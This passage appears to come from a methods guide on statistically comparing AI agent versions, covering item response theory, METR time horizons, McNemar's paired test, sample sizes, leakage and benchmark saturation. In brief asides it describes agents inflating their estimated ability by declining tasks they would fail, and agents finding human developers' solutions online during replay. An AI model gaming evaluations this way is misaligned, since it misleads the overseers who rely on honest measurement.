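The simplest version is named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. Suppose an agent's odds of solving a task equal the agent's strength divided by the task's resistance. An agent of strength 6 then has odds of 3 on a task of resistance 2, which is a success rate of 75%. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction. If ability is the logarithm of strength and difficulty is the logarithm of resistance, then

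Log-odds of success = ability − difficulty

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

An agent solves half of the tasks whose difficulty equals its ability, 73% of tasks one unit easier, and 27% of tasks one unit harder.

Suppose agent A solves 50% of its tasks, all of difficulty 0, and agent B solves 73% of its tasks, all of difficulty −1. A's log-odds of success are 0, so its ability is 0. B's log-odds are ln(0.73 ÷ 0.27), or about 1, and adding the difficulty of −1 gives an ability of about 0 as well. The 23-point gap in their solve rates comes entirely from B's easier tasks.

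The same calculation works on the two-month example. If the agent's month-1 ability is set to 0, its success rates of 90%, 60% and 20% put the three difficulties at −2.20, −0.41 and +1.39. The best estimate of its month-2 ability is the value at which the expected number of successes equals the 781 observed. The expected number is 778 at an ability of 0 and 781 at 0.02, so the estimate is 0.02. This means the agent's odds of success on a given task rose by about 2%, whereas the odds calculated from the raw totals rose by 76%. The 95% interval for the month-2 ability is −0.15 to +0.20 if the month-1 difficulties are exactly right. Those difficulties are also estimates, and allowing for their error widens the interval to about −0.25 to +0.25.

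The model assumes that the ratio between two agents' odds of success is the same on every task. If one agent's ability is one unit higher than the other's, its odds are 2.7 times as high on both trivial and nearly impossible tasks. Much of the criticism later in this section concerns this assumption.

### Tasks that separate agents well or badly

The two-parameter model gives each task a discrimination, a, as well as a difficulty:

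P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

An agent one unit above a task's difficulty solves it 62% of the time if the discrimination a is 0.5 and 88% of the time if a is 2. If a is 0, every agent has a 50% chance and the result carries no information about ability. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) points out that even some strong models failed tasks with flat curves. A test that rejects correct solutions could produce such a curve, so low discrimination is a good reason to inspect a task.

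In the Rasch model, agents that attempt the same tasks rank by the number they solve. The two-parameter model weights each success by the task's discrimination, so an agent that solves one task with a discrimination of 2 outranks an agent that solves three tasks with a discrimination of 0.5 each. This ranking is sensible if the three tasks have faulty tests, but a customer whose own work resembles those tasks could reasonably object to it.

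### Estimation

A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed results most probable. For the Rasch model, it can start with guessed values and adjust each agent's ability until the expected number of successes on the tasks the agent attempted equals the actual number. It then adjusts each task's difficulty until the expected number of agents that solve it equals the actual number, and repeats both steps until the values barely change.

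Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AGI-Elo*, use the rating system from chess instead. They treat each attempt as a match between an agent and a test case, and update both ratings afterwards. An agent loses more points for failing an easy case than for failing a hard one. A 400-point difference in rating corresponds to a tenfold difference in the odds of success, so one unit of Rasch ability is about 174 points.

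A task that no agent has solved has no finite difficulty estimate, because raising the estimate always improves the fit. Evaluators usually get a finite estimate by assuming in advance that extreme difficulties are unlikely, but the estimate then depends heavily on that assumption. *BRIDGE*, which infers human completion times from models' results, left out cybersecurity tasks that every model had failed because their difficulty estimates were unreliable. IRT's estimates are therefore least certain for the hardest tasks, and claims of progress on hard cases depend on those tasks.

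### The arbitrary zero and anchor tasks

Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves each success probability unchanged, because only the difference between ability and difficulty matters. The zero of the scale is therefore arbitrary. Most software sets either the average ability or the average difficulty to zero.

Fitting a separate model to each month can bring back the error that the model was supposed to remove. Suppose several agents worked on each month's cases, and an evaluator sets the average difficulty to zero in each month's model. Month 2's cases are easier on average, so zero stands for easier work in that month. An agent that had not changed would have an estimated ability of 0.94 in month 1 and 1.52 in month 2.

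Anchor tasks, which appear in both sets, correct this. If some medium cases appear in both months, their difficulty is 0.54 on the first scale and 1.11 on the second. The cases are identical, so the difference of 0.57 must come from the scales. Subtracting 0.57 from the month-2 ability gives 0.95, the same as in month 1 apart from rounding.

The evaluator needs enough anchors because any error in this shift carries over directly into the comparison. If each anchor's difficulty has a standard error of 0.5 in each fit, the shift has a standard error of 0.10 with 50 anchors and 0.32 with five.

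An agent can also link two sets of tasks by attempting some from each. For example, a company could keep a frozen copy of the month-1 agent and run it on the month-2 cases. The link may be indirect, as when two agents share no tasks but each shares some with a third. Without a link, no number of results can show which of two agents is more capable, since one may have had easier tasks.

### Testing a claim of improvement

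To test whether a new version is better, an evaluator fixes the difficulties of the anchor tasks at values estimated from other agents' results, estimates each version's ability on those tasks, and compares the two estimates with their uncertainty intervals. For example, the anchors might be 400 tasks, half with difficulty −1 and half with difficulty +1.

| Anchor tasks | Old version solved | New version solved | Expected from the new version's ability |
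|---|---|---|---|
| 200 easy | 146 (73%) | 176 (88%) | 160 |
| 200 hard | 54 (27%) | 54 (27%) | 70 |
| All 400 | 200 (50%) | 230 (57.5%) | 230 |

The old version's ability is 0 and the new version's is 0.38. The interval on the gain runs from 0.07 to 0.70, so the gain is statistically significant, but all of it is on easy tasks. The new version solved 16 more easy tasks and 16 fewer hard ones than expected for an ability of 0.38. Its ability, estimated separately for each group, is 0.99 on the easy tasks and 0.01 on the hard ones, and the interval on that difference runs from about 0.5 to 1.5.

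When a task is easier or harder for one agent than that agent's overall ability predicts, psychologists call the pattern differential item functioning. The evaluator can run the same test on groups of familiar and unfamiliar tasks, such as public problems and newly written ones. As with strata, it is best to choose the groups in advance, because testing 400 tasks one at a time at the 5% significance level would flag about 20 by chance.

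Although the table does not show it, the test results fit two descriptions equally well. Either the new version's ability is unchanged and the easy tasks have become easier for it, or its ability rose by one unit and the hard tasks have become harder for it. Only the choice of anchors decides between these descriptions. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) faced this problem with translated benchmarks. The classical test requires groups matched on ability, but the language of a test affects a model's overall performance, so there was no clear ability to match on. The study instead compared how the tasks ranked in each language. For a claim about hard cases, the evaluator can avoid the problem by reporting ability on the hard anchors alone.

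### When every agent attempts every task

In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) planted security flaws in open-source software and asked eleven agents to find and repair them, with no hint of their type or location. Every agent attempted all 250 tasks four times. The Rasch model isn't needed just to rank the agents, because with complete data like these, as Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues note, the estimated abilities follow the order of the raw success rates.

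The model does, however, place agents and tasks on the same scale. It puts 66 tasks (interval 48 to 78) above the ability of the strongest agent, Claude Opus 5.5, so it predicts a success rate below 50% on each of them. On the task of median difficulty, the predicted success rate is 77% for the four leading agents, 61% for the next two and 42% for the other five. The top group's ability is therefore about 1.5 units higher than the bottom group's. If the model is right, when the bottom group solves a task 10% of the time, the leading agents should solve it about 34% of the time.

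The published results also provide a check on the item response model. Under the model, agents of nearly equal ability should have mixed results (both successes and failures in four attempts) on about the same number of tasks. GPT-6 Astra, with an overall success rate of 64.2%, had mixed results on 44 tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5, at 67.1%, had them on 66. That gap is probably too large to be due to chance. GPT-6 Astra seems to be more consistent from one attempt to the next, which a single ability score does not capture.

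*CWE-bench* could also be used in future to test whether models are already familiar with its tasks, because 100 are public and 150 are secret. Gemini 4 Argon solved 67.8% of the public tasks and 63.2% of the secret ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 41.5% and 47.8%. These gaps are only about one standard error, given how much results vary between tasks. If later versions gained much more on the public tasks than on the secret ones, memorisation would be a likely explanation.

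### Separating the model from the scaffold

An agent may improve because of a better language model or a better scaffold. *Agent psychometrics* splits the two in data from four coding benchmarks:

Log-odds of success = model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty

The split also helps link leaderboards that would otherwise have almost nothing in common, because many models and scaffolds appear on more than one leaderboard, while few complete agents do.

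The researchers tested the split by predicting results for model-scaffold combinations they had left out. On SWE-bench Verified, the AUC was 0.930, compared with 0.852 for a prediction from each task's past success rate and 0.949 for a model fitted to all the results. The method works only if the model and the scaffold have each appeared in some other combination. If a company releases a new model and a new scaffold together, and nobody tests them separately, the data cannot show which one produced the gain.

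The good predictions are weaker evidence that model and scaffold abilities add together. In a related test, adding the two abilities gave an AUC of 0.939, while using only the larger gave 0.937. The researchers also warn that separating the two abilities may stop working as companies train models alongside their own specialised scaffolds.

Results on unseen tasks were harder to predict than results on unseen combinations of agent and task. The researchers estimated difficulty from a task's description, tests, reference solution and code repository. For new tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the AUC was 0.841, compared with 0.718 when predicting from each agent's average. For two benchmarks they left out entirely, the best AUCs were 0.696 and 0.743, compared with 0.571 and 0.637 from averages and about 0.91 with full data. The method would probably do worse on live work, because a customer's request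 has no reference solution.

Existing difficulty estimates can also reduce the number of tasks needed to test a new agent. The evaluator starts with a predicted ability, runs the task that is most informative at that ability, updates the estimate and repeats. For 30 new combinations on SWE-bench Verified, the prediction alone was off by 0.79 units on average. Random testing needed about ten tasks to reach the same accuracy. After about 40 tasks, the starting prediction no longer helped.

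### Ranking agents with fewer tasks

A task is most informative about an agent that has a 50% chance of solving it. In the Rasch model, the information from one attempt is p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.09 at 10% and about 0.02 at 2%.

Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, turned this into a simple rule: run new agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of past attempts solved. The rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks from seven benchmarks but barely changed the rankings. When Ndzomga tested it on scaffolds whose results had not been used to choose the tasks, the average rank correlation with the full benchmark was 0.93.

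Some of that agreement is automatic, because the full score includes the selected tasks. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of 89 tasks in text-only terminals, random sets of the same size did just as well on average. The rule helped much more on Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, where it averaged 0.92, compared with 0.81 for random sets.

Predictions of absolute scores transferred poorly to new scaffolds. Ndzomga used the selected tasks to predict each agent's score on the full benchmark. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the predictions explained 90% of the variation between agents when other agents with the same scaffold were in the data, but only 65% when the scaffold was new. The rank correlation fell only from 0.95 to 0.92. On Online Mind2Web, the predicted scores for new scaffolds were less accurate than giving every agent the average score, although the ranking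 was still good. A reduced test can therefore show that a new version ranks above an old one, but it is poor evidence for claims such as "our agent now solves 70% of tasks".

The rule is also unsuitable for claims about hard cases, because it discards tasks that agents solve less than 30% of the time. Ndzomga found that ranking agents by the hardest tasks alone worked badly, with a correlation of 0.64, since nearly every agent fails them. An evaluator studying hard cases needs to keep such tasks and run many more of them. Measuring ability with the same precision takes nearly three times as many attempts at a 10% success rate as at 50%.

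The selection also goes out of date. If an agent's ability rises by two units, a task it used to solve half the time becomes one it solves 88% of the time, and each attempt gives less than half as much information. Ndzomga recommends rerunning the full benchmark after a large jump in capability.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon comes from a similar model in which human completion time takes the place of estimated difficulty. Besides the 50% horizon, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports an 80% horizon, for tasks that an agent should complete four times in five. For each AI model, METR fits the equation

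Log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(human minutes)

Here α is the log-odds of success on a one-minute task, and β is the amount the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the log-odds are zero, which is 2^(α/β) minutes. If α is 4 and β is 0.8, the horizon is 2⁵, or 32 minutes, and the agent has a 31% chance of success on a 64-minute task.

The results are comparable across models because the tasks and their human times stay fixed. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes about eight runs per task for each model, most with the same scaffold. Human time is also an outside scale, so it gives the units a meaning that Rasch abilities lack. When METR (2026) moved to its current task set, Time Horizon 1.1, it re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, which could serve as links between the old and new sets. The new horizons were generally within the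 old confidence intervals. METR left out some of the other models because they were no longer available or had been far from the frontier.

In the original method, each model has its own β, so the order of two models can depend on the chosen success rate. The model in the example has a 50% horizon of 32 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 10. A model with an α of 2.4 and a β of 0.4 has horizons of 64 and 6 minutes, so it ranks above the example model at 50% but below it at 80%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that a version with one shared β, which a METR researcher had tried, predicts held-out results better. Sharing β also makes the ratio between two models' horizons the same at every success rate, so their order no longer depends on the rate chosen.

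The horizon becomes unreliable when an agent solves most of the longest tasks, because the 50% point then lies beyond the data. Suppose an agent solves 95% of one-hour tasks and 80% of eight-hour tasks. Extending the line through those two points gives a horizon of 51 hours. With 20 eight-hour tasks, one more failure would lower the eight-hour rate to 75% and the horizon to 28 hours, while one more success would raise them to 85% and 158 hours.

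The longest tasks in METR's set take people about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian say the chart ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026, although METR says on its page that it plans periodic updates. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason to expect longer tasks to follow the same line.

Even within the current range, the line relating difficulty to human time is not straight. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and estimated the shape of the curve from the data. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase. Their curve predicted held-out results better than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement in prediction came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the two methods nearly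 agree for the strongest models.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated Rasch abilities from the same results. After rescaling, the estimates were almost identical to METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996). The chart may therefore show models' ability on METR's tasks better than it shows the length of task they can handle.

### Checking the assumptions

All these models use a single ability for each agent across every kind of task. In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report that different agents lead on different types of security flaw, and they present this as evidence that one score hides important differences. But the four leading agents are within three points of each other overall, and each type has only 17 to 40 tasks, so chance alone would often change which agent leads. A better test is whether a model with two or more abilities per agent predicts held-out results more accurately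 than a model with one, which the one-ability fit alone can't show.

The models also treat attempts as independent once ability and difficulty are known. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs of one AI model on one METR task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected from independent runs with the success rates from METR's line. Some of the excess must come from differences in difficulty that human time doesn't capture, and the rest may come from an agent repeating the same approach on every run. If the correlation between runs is 0.5, eight runs carry about as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and intervals that count all eight as independent are far too narrow. Similar tasks raise the same problem, since the 228 tasks belong to only 79 families. Resampling whole families gives more realistic intervals.

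Another assumption is that task difficulties stay the same from one generation of models to the next. They may change because new models can learn published answers, and their makers can train them on a particular kind of work. To check, an evaluator can estimate the difficulties separately from older and newer agents and plot one set against the other. Tasks that have become easier by the same amount lie on a line. Only tasks far from that line are suspect, and they should not serve as anchors.

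Finally, whether an attempt is missing must not depend on whether the agent would have succeeded. In *BRIDGE*, 51% of model-task pairs have results. The rest are missing because of limited computing budgets and incomplete records, which are fairly harmless reasons. A router that diverts cases only because they are hard also does little damage if the difficulties are known, because the item response model accounts for the remaining cases being easier. But an agent that declines tasks it would probably fail inflates its estimated ability. Suppose an agent of ability 0 faces 100 tasks of difficulty 0, solves 50 and declines 30 of the 50 that it would have failed. Its success rate on the remaining 70 is 71%, and its estimated ability rises to 0.92. *CWE-bench* avoids this by counting an attempt as a failure when a model's safety filter blocks it, though its scores then combine refusals with lack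 of skill.

### Disputes about what the scale means

One objection to IRT is that its units have no meaning outside the model, so a manager can't tell from an ability of 1.5 what work an agent can do. *BRIDGE* addresses this by converting difficulty into the time a task takes humans. On METR's tasks, human time explained 81% of the variation in estimated difficulty, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to tasks about 2.3 times as long. Even with a strong overall fit, the relationship can be flat over part of the range, as Nguyen and Fithian found, so the conversion is more reliable over the whole range than within part of it.

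The conversion to human time may also fail outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding of a low correlation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and a similar result by Mertens and colleagues for a broad range of paid work. They reply that this is an objection to human time as the unit. Agents may still differ along a single scale of ability, even if nobody has found a familiar quantity that matches it. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses IRT to combine many benchmarks into a single scale without converting it to human time, but its scores are harder to interpret.

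Ndzomga responds by reporting only rankings instead of trying to measure absolute ability. He argues that absolute scores are misleading however many tasks the evaluator runs, because benchmark tasks are a convenience sample and scores depend on the scaffold. Rankings are less affected, because stretching or shifting every score in the same way doesn't change the order. This reasoning holds only for distortions that affect all agents alike, so an agent trained on the benchmark's tasks would still move up the ranking.

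## Running both versions on the same cases

The methods so far correct for differences between the cases that two versions of an agent received. An evaluator who runs both versions on one fixed set of cases doesn't need this correction, because the case mix is identical, even in kinds of difficulty that nobody has thought to measure. Difficulty labels still help the evaluator choose the cases and report the hard ones separately, but a wrong label can't bias the overall comparison, because it applies to both versions.

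A fixed set also records which version solved each case, and this makes the comparison more precise.

### McNemar's test on 200 hard cases

Suppose the old and new versions each attempt the same 200 hard cases once.

| | New version solves | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version solves | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Old version fails | 26 | 134 | 160 |
| Total | 56 | 144 | 200 |

The success rate rises from 20% to 28%. The 164 cases on which the versions agree give no information about which is better. That leaves 36 discordant pairs, which are cases that one version solves and the other fails. If the versions were equally good, each discordant pair would be as likely to favour one as the other, and the expected split would be 18 to 18. Quinn McNemar's test, published in 1947, measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

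χ² = (26 − 10)² ÷ (26 + 10) = 7.1

Chance alone would produce a value this large less than one time in a hundred (p = 0.008). An evaluator with only the totals, 40 of 200 and 56 of 200, would have to treat them as separate samples. The usual test would then give p = 0.06, so the same 8-point rise would not be significant.

The formula is an approximation that is unreliable when there are few discordant pairs. An exact calculation, which treats the 36 discordant pairs as fair coin tosses, gives p = 0.011. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found the exact test too cautious and recommend a "mid-p" version, which counts half the probability of the observed split. Here it gives p = 0.008, the same as the formula.

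### The paired standard error

To put an interval on the gain, the evaluator scores each case +1 if only the new version solves it, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 if they agree. The mean of these scores is the gain, (26 − 10) ÷ 200 = 0.08. Squaring turns every discordant pair into 1, so the mean square is 36 ÷ 200 = 0.18. The variance is the mean square minus the square of the mean:

0.18 − 0.08² = 0.1736

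Standard error = √(0.1736 ÷ 200) = 2.9 percentage points

When both versions run on the same cases, the 95% interval on the gain is 2.2 to 13.8 points. With separate samples, the variances of the two versions add (0.1600 + 0.2016 = 0.3616), so the standard error is 4.3 points and the interval is −0.3 to 16.3 points.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of language model tests, shows where the improvement comes from:

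Variance of the difference = variance (old) + variance (new) − 2 × covariance

The covariance measures how much the two versions tend to succeed on the same cases. Here they both solve the same 15% of cases. If their results were independent, they would both solve 0.20 × 0.28 = 5.6%, so the covariance is 0.15 − 0.056 = 0.094. Subtracting it twice from 0.3616 gives 0.1736 again. Pairing roughly halves the variance, as doubling the number of cases would.

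### The ten lost cases

The new version solved 16 more hard cases overall, but it failed ten of the hard cases that the old one solved, or a quarter of them. The rise from 20% to 28% doesn't show these losses, because 16 gains and no losses would have produced the same rise. A customer whose work resembles the ten lost cases may be worse off after the upgrade, so the evaluator should read them and look for something they share, such as a tool that the new version uses badly.

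Some or all of the losses may be luck, however. With moderate random variation between runs, an unchanged agent that attempted the 200 cases twice might solve 12 only in the first run and another 12 only in the second. To find out, the evaluator can run both versions several more times on the ten cases and count only those runs. If the old version still solves most of the cases and the new one solves almost none, the losses are real.

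### Agents that give different results each time

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much luck affects a benchmark score. They ran three models in two scaffolds at two temperature settings (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word), ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs. Each configuration's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

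Small differences early in a run can decide its outcome. In one example, two runs of the same model produced the same first 93 tokens at temperature zero, which in theory removes the randomness. One run then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task. Lowering the temperature can also change the agent's ability. One model's success rate fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at temperature zero. Miller advises against adjusting the temperature just to get steadier scores.

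Repeated runs are a better remedy. If each version attempts each of n cases K times, Miller's formula for the variance of the estimated gain is

(ω² + σ²(old) ÷ K + σ²(new) ÷ K) ÷ n

Here ω² is how much the true difference between the versions varies from case to case, and each σ² is the random variation between runs of one version. In the example, the three terms add up to 0.1736 when K is 1. Suppose each σ² is 0.06, so ω² is 0.0536. Five runs per case would lower the standard error from 2.9 points to 2.0, and no number of runs could bring it below 1.6. Using the same total number of runs on 1,000 different hard cases, one run each, would lower it to 1.3. Repeats are mainly useful when hard cases are scarce.

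Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark per agent, and a 1-point gain about 36. These numbers apply to gains on those 500 tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes the noise in an agent's answers from the noise in the choice of questions, and repeated runs reduce only the first. A company that wants to estimate the gain on next month's cases has to allow for both.

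Repeated runs of the same task do not count as extra cases. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison with three repeats of each of five tasks. Averaging the repeats leaves five paired observations, and the test statistic of 2.41 fell short of the 2.78 needed for significance. When consistency matters, an evaluator can instead count a case as solved only if every repeat succeeds, then apply McNemar's test to those results, as *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) does.

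A harder problem arises when something affects a whole run at once. In *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026), one configuration's average score on the same 200 cases ranged from 0.245 to 0.636 over three repetitions. Independent luck on each case would normally move such an average by only a few hundredths. A test that treats the cases as independent will then greatly overstate the certainty of its result, so the study also compares the averages of whole runs. That comparison avoids the error but has little statistical power, because there are only three runs on each side. Model providers can also change their software or hardware without notice, so evaluators should alternate the old and new versions over the same hours instead of running them in different weeks.

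Luck matters most when a team judges agents by a single task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had three scaffolds, each with two models, improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each combination 52 times. The typical standard deviation of scores across identical runs (0.0107) was larger than the gap between the best and worst combinations' averages (0.0095). Comparisons using three runs per combination put the weaker one ahead 28% to 44% of the time, and reliable comparisons would have needed roughly 39 to 113 runs per combination.

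### Related cases

Ten bugs in one code repository, or ten refunds under one unusual policy, are not independent evidence, because a version that has learned the repository's conventions may improve on all ten bugs. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add up the differences within each group of related cases before calculating the variance. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error for one model's score was three times the ordinary one.

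The correction could make the result for the 200 hard cases inconclusive. If the cases came in 40 groups of five, and the differences within a group had a correlation of 0.3, the variance would be 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as large. The standard error would rise to 4.4 points, and the interval would run from −0.6 to 16.6, which includes zero. Where possible, an evaluator should add cases from new customers or repositories instead of more from the same ones.

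### How many hard cases are enough

The number of cases needed depends on the gain to detect, δ, and on the share of cases on which the versions disagree, d. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% level, the standard formula, published by Connor in 1987, is

n = (1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − δ²))² ÷ δ²

The table assumes that the old version solves 20% of hard cases and the versions disagree on 18%, as in the example.

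| Gain to detect | Cases if both versions run the same ones | Cases per version if they run different ones |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 3,530 | 6,510 |
| 5 points | 560 | 1,090 |
| 8 points | 220 | 440 |
| 10 points | 140 | 290 |

The number of cases needed depends heavily on how often the two versions disagree. Detecting a 5-point gain takes about 310 cases if they disagree on 10% of them, and 940 if they disagree on 30%. A small pilot run gives a usable estimate of the disagreement rate. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares 40 pairs of models on question-and-answer benchmarks. Pairing reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15, but by a factor of only 1.33 for the pair that benefited least.

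Miller's planning example mistakenly understates how much pairing helps. For two models whose scores have a correlation of 0.5, he says that pairing lowers the variance by a third and concludes that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. By his formula, pairing lowers the variance by half, so about 727 questions would be enough. His general advice that a new test should have at least 1,000 questions is still sensible, because agents' randomness would raise the number needed.

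### Building the set from past cases

A random sample of recent cases would represent the workload well but contain few hard ones. An evaluator can instead sort past cases by difficulty, draw extra hard ones at random, and restore the true mix when calculating the overall rate. For example, 400 cases drawn from month 1 might give these results:

| | Cases in the set | Share of real workload | Old version solves | New version solves |
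|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 50% | 90 | 91 |
| Medium | 100 | 30% | 60 | 60 |
| Hard | 200 | 20% | 40 | 56 |

The raw rate rises from 47.5% to 51.8%, but half the cases in the test set are hard. Weighted by the real shares of easy, medium and hard cases, the rate rises from 67.0% to 69.1%. If the versions disagree on nine easy cases and 20 medium ones, the interval on this 2.1-point gain runs from −2.0 to +6.2 points. The set can therefore show a gain on hard cases, but it is too small to show that the overall rate improved.

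Weighting the results cannot account for tasks that users never sent or messy cases that the evaluator filtered out. The evaluator should also rerun the old version instead of using its recorded results, which may reflect an easier scoring rule or help from a person. If the evaluator picked cases that the old version had failed, using the recorded results will also make the new version look better than it is, because of regression to the mean.

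### Replay in a restored environment

To replay a case, the evaluator restores the files, data and tools as they were when the case arrived. In its August 2025 *Research Update*, METR did this for 18 tasks from two open-source projects. It started each task from the same version of the code as the human developer, and installed and tested the necessary software in advance.

Even so, the agent found the human developer's solution on GitHub in several runs, because the projects were public. METR excluded those runs, checked the other runs on the same tasks and found a few more. In a paired comparison, the evaluator would have to drop such a case for both versions, or rerun it for both with the internet blocked. Dropping only the affected run would again leave the two versions with different cases.

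Blocking the internet creates another difficulty because some tasks need it. A travel booking depends on that day's prices, and a support case may depend on what the customer writes back. The evaluator can supply recorded prices and a simulated customer, but a new version may ask a question that the real customer never answered. Replay therefore works best for self-contained work such as bug fixes. Evaluators also need a rule for timeouts and crashes. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) advises them to decide before the first run whether a missing result counts as a failure, and to publish the number of missing results.

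### Random assignment of live cases

When cases can't be replayed, a router can assign each new case to the old or new version at random. Each case then has only one result, so the evaluator loses the precision gained from pairing. The two versions get the same case mix on average, though not exactly. Randomising separately within each difficulty group keeps the known groups balanced.

A company with 200 hard cases a month would need about eleven months to detect a 5-point gain if it split new cases between the two versions, because each version needs 1,090 hard cases. If it instead ran both versions on the same past cases, 560 would be enough, or about three months of records.

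Live assignment can also go wrong while it is running. Staff may move a worrying case from the new version to the old one, so the evaluator must count every case under the version it was first assigned to. One version may affect the other's work by changing a shared database or code repository. A customer who deals with both versions may start sending hard cases only on days when the better one answers. Assigning each customer to a single version prevents this, but it reduces the effective sample size because a customer's cases are related. Random assignment also can't correct for tasks that people hold back, as METR found in its experiment with developers.

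### How a fixed set ages

Once cases are public, they can enter the training data of later models. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which models that saw only a bug's description identified the faulty file 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, but 53% of the time for unfamiliar repositories. In their own check, they found no clear tendency for leading agents to do better on older bugs, though they note that age is only a rough proxy for exposure. Leakage especially distorts comparisons between versions because the newer model usually has more recent training data. It may have seen answers that the older model had not, which would look like improvement in a paired comparison. Private cases reduce this risk. The evaluator can also add cases that arose after both models' training ended and check whether the gain is similar on them.

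Developers can also tune an agent to the set without anyone leaking an answer. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good variants on the 200 hard cases. With the random variation assumed earlier, the best of them will score about 3 points above its true rate on those cases. If the team reports that score, part of the gain comes from picking the luckiest variant. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested coding agents on building other agents and found that they fitted the cases they could see. On the benchmark's optimisation tasks, no coding agent closed, on average, more than 5% of the remaining gap to the target on unseen cases. The flight-delay programs in Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's study kept only a third of their gain when tested on flights from the following year. Teams should therefore develop on one part of the set and keep another part locked until the final comparison.

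A set is saturated when the agents under comparison solve nearly all the same cases. Liu and colleagues report that the ten best submissions to SWE-bench Verified all solved the same 285 of the 500 tasks and all failed another 51, which left only 164 tasks to tell them apart. McNemar's test found no significant difference within any of the 29 neighbouring pairs among the top 30 entries. It found one in 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs on the full SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294 tasks and a much wider range of scores. Deleting the uninformative tasks from SWE-bench Verified more than doubled the spread of scores but separated no more pairs, because the test already ignored those tasks. Liu and colleagues estimate that separating the leading pairs that were not exactly tied would typically take about 26,000 tasks of the same kind.

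The scoring rule can cause some of the saturation. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) re-scored the published results of ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests. The ten best models fell into three statistically distinct groups by contest score, but only one group when each contest was scored as a pass or fail depending on whether the model beat the median human. Nearly half of the runs beat the median human, and a pass gave no credit for the margin. Where a task has a natural measure of quality, such as the speed of a program, the evaluator should keep it alongside the pass or fail result.

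Finally, the environment around the set changes, as when a website redesigns its pages, a software library drops a function, or faster hardware lets a slow solution finish in time. The evaluator should therefore rerun the old version whenever they test the new one, instead of relying on a stored score. The workload changes too, so the set occasionally needs fresh cases. Agents that attempt both the old and the fresh cases can link the two sets, as in item response theory. When Dong and colleagues split ALE-Bench into an easier and a harder half, rerunning three reference agents linked the halves almost as accurately as rerunning every old model.

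### Test errors larger than the gaps

Pairing ensures that both versions face the same cases, but scoring errors can still distort the comparison. Dong and colleagues also examined the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified, using results from a separate project that had rechecked the agents' passing solutions with stricter tests. The stricter tests rejected 17.7% of these solutions for the median agent. The share ranged from 10.8% to 23.2%, and the differences between agents were larger than chance would explain. Neighbouring agents on the leaderboard were typically only 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points apart, or one or two tasks out of 500.

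Correcting the scores reversed the order of 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs of agents that were not tied. But about 8 pairs also changed places when Dong and colleagues removed the same share of passes at random, so the order of neighbours was mostly noise before the correction. The stricter tests made a clearer difference at the top, where the group of agents that could not be told apart from the leader shrank from 23 to 5.

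These results assume that the stricter tests are correct, but those tests may reject some valid solutions. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found that the original tests also reject valid solutions, and Dong and colleagues had no data on how often this happens to each agent.

Errors of this size would matter even for the 8-point gain on hard cases. If stricter tests rejected 17.7% of both versions' successes, the gain would shrink to 6.6 points. If they rejected 10.8% of the old version's successes and 23.2% of the new one's, the lowest and highest rates in the study, the gain would shrink to 3.7 points.

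### The same work under automatic and human scoring

Automatic tests may also measure something narrower than what the user wants. In the August 2025 study, an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human developers' tests in 38% of its attempts (±19 points). METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions, one per task, and judged that none was ready to merge into the project.

| Problem | Failed the tests (11 submissions) | Passed the tests (4 submissions) |
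|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or poor | 89% | 75% |
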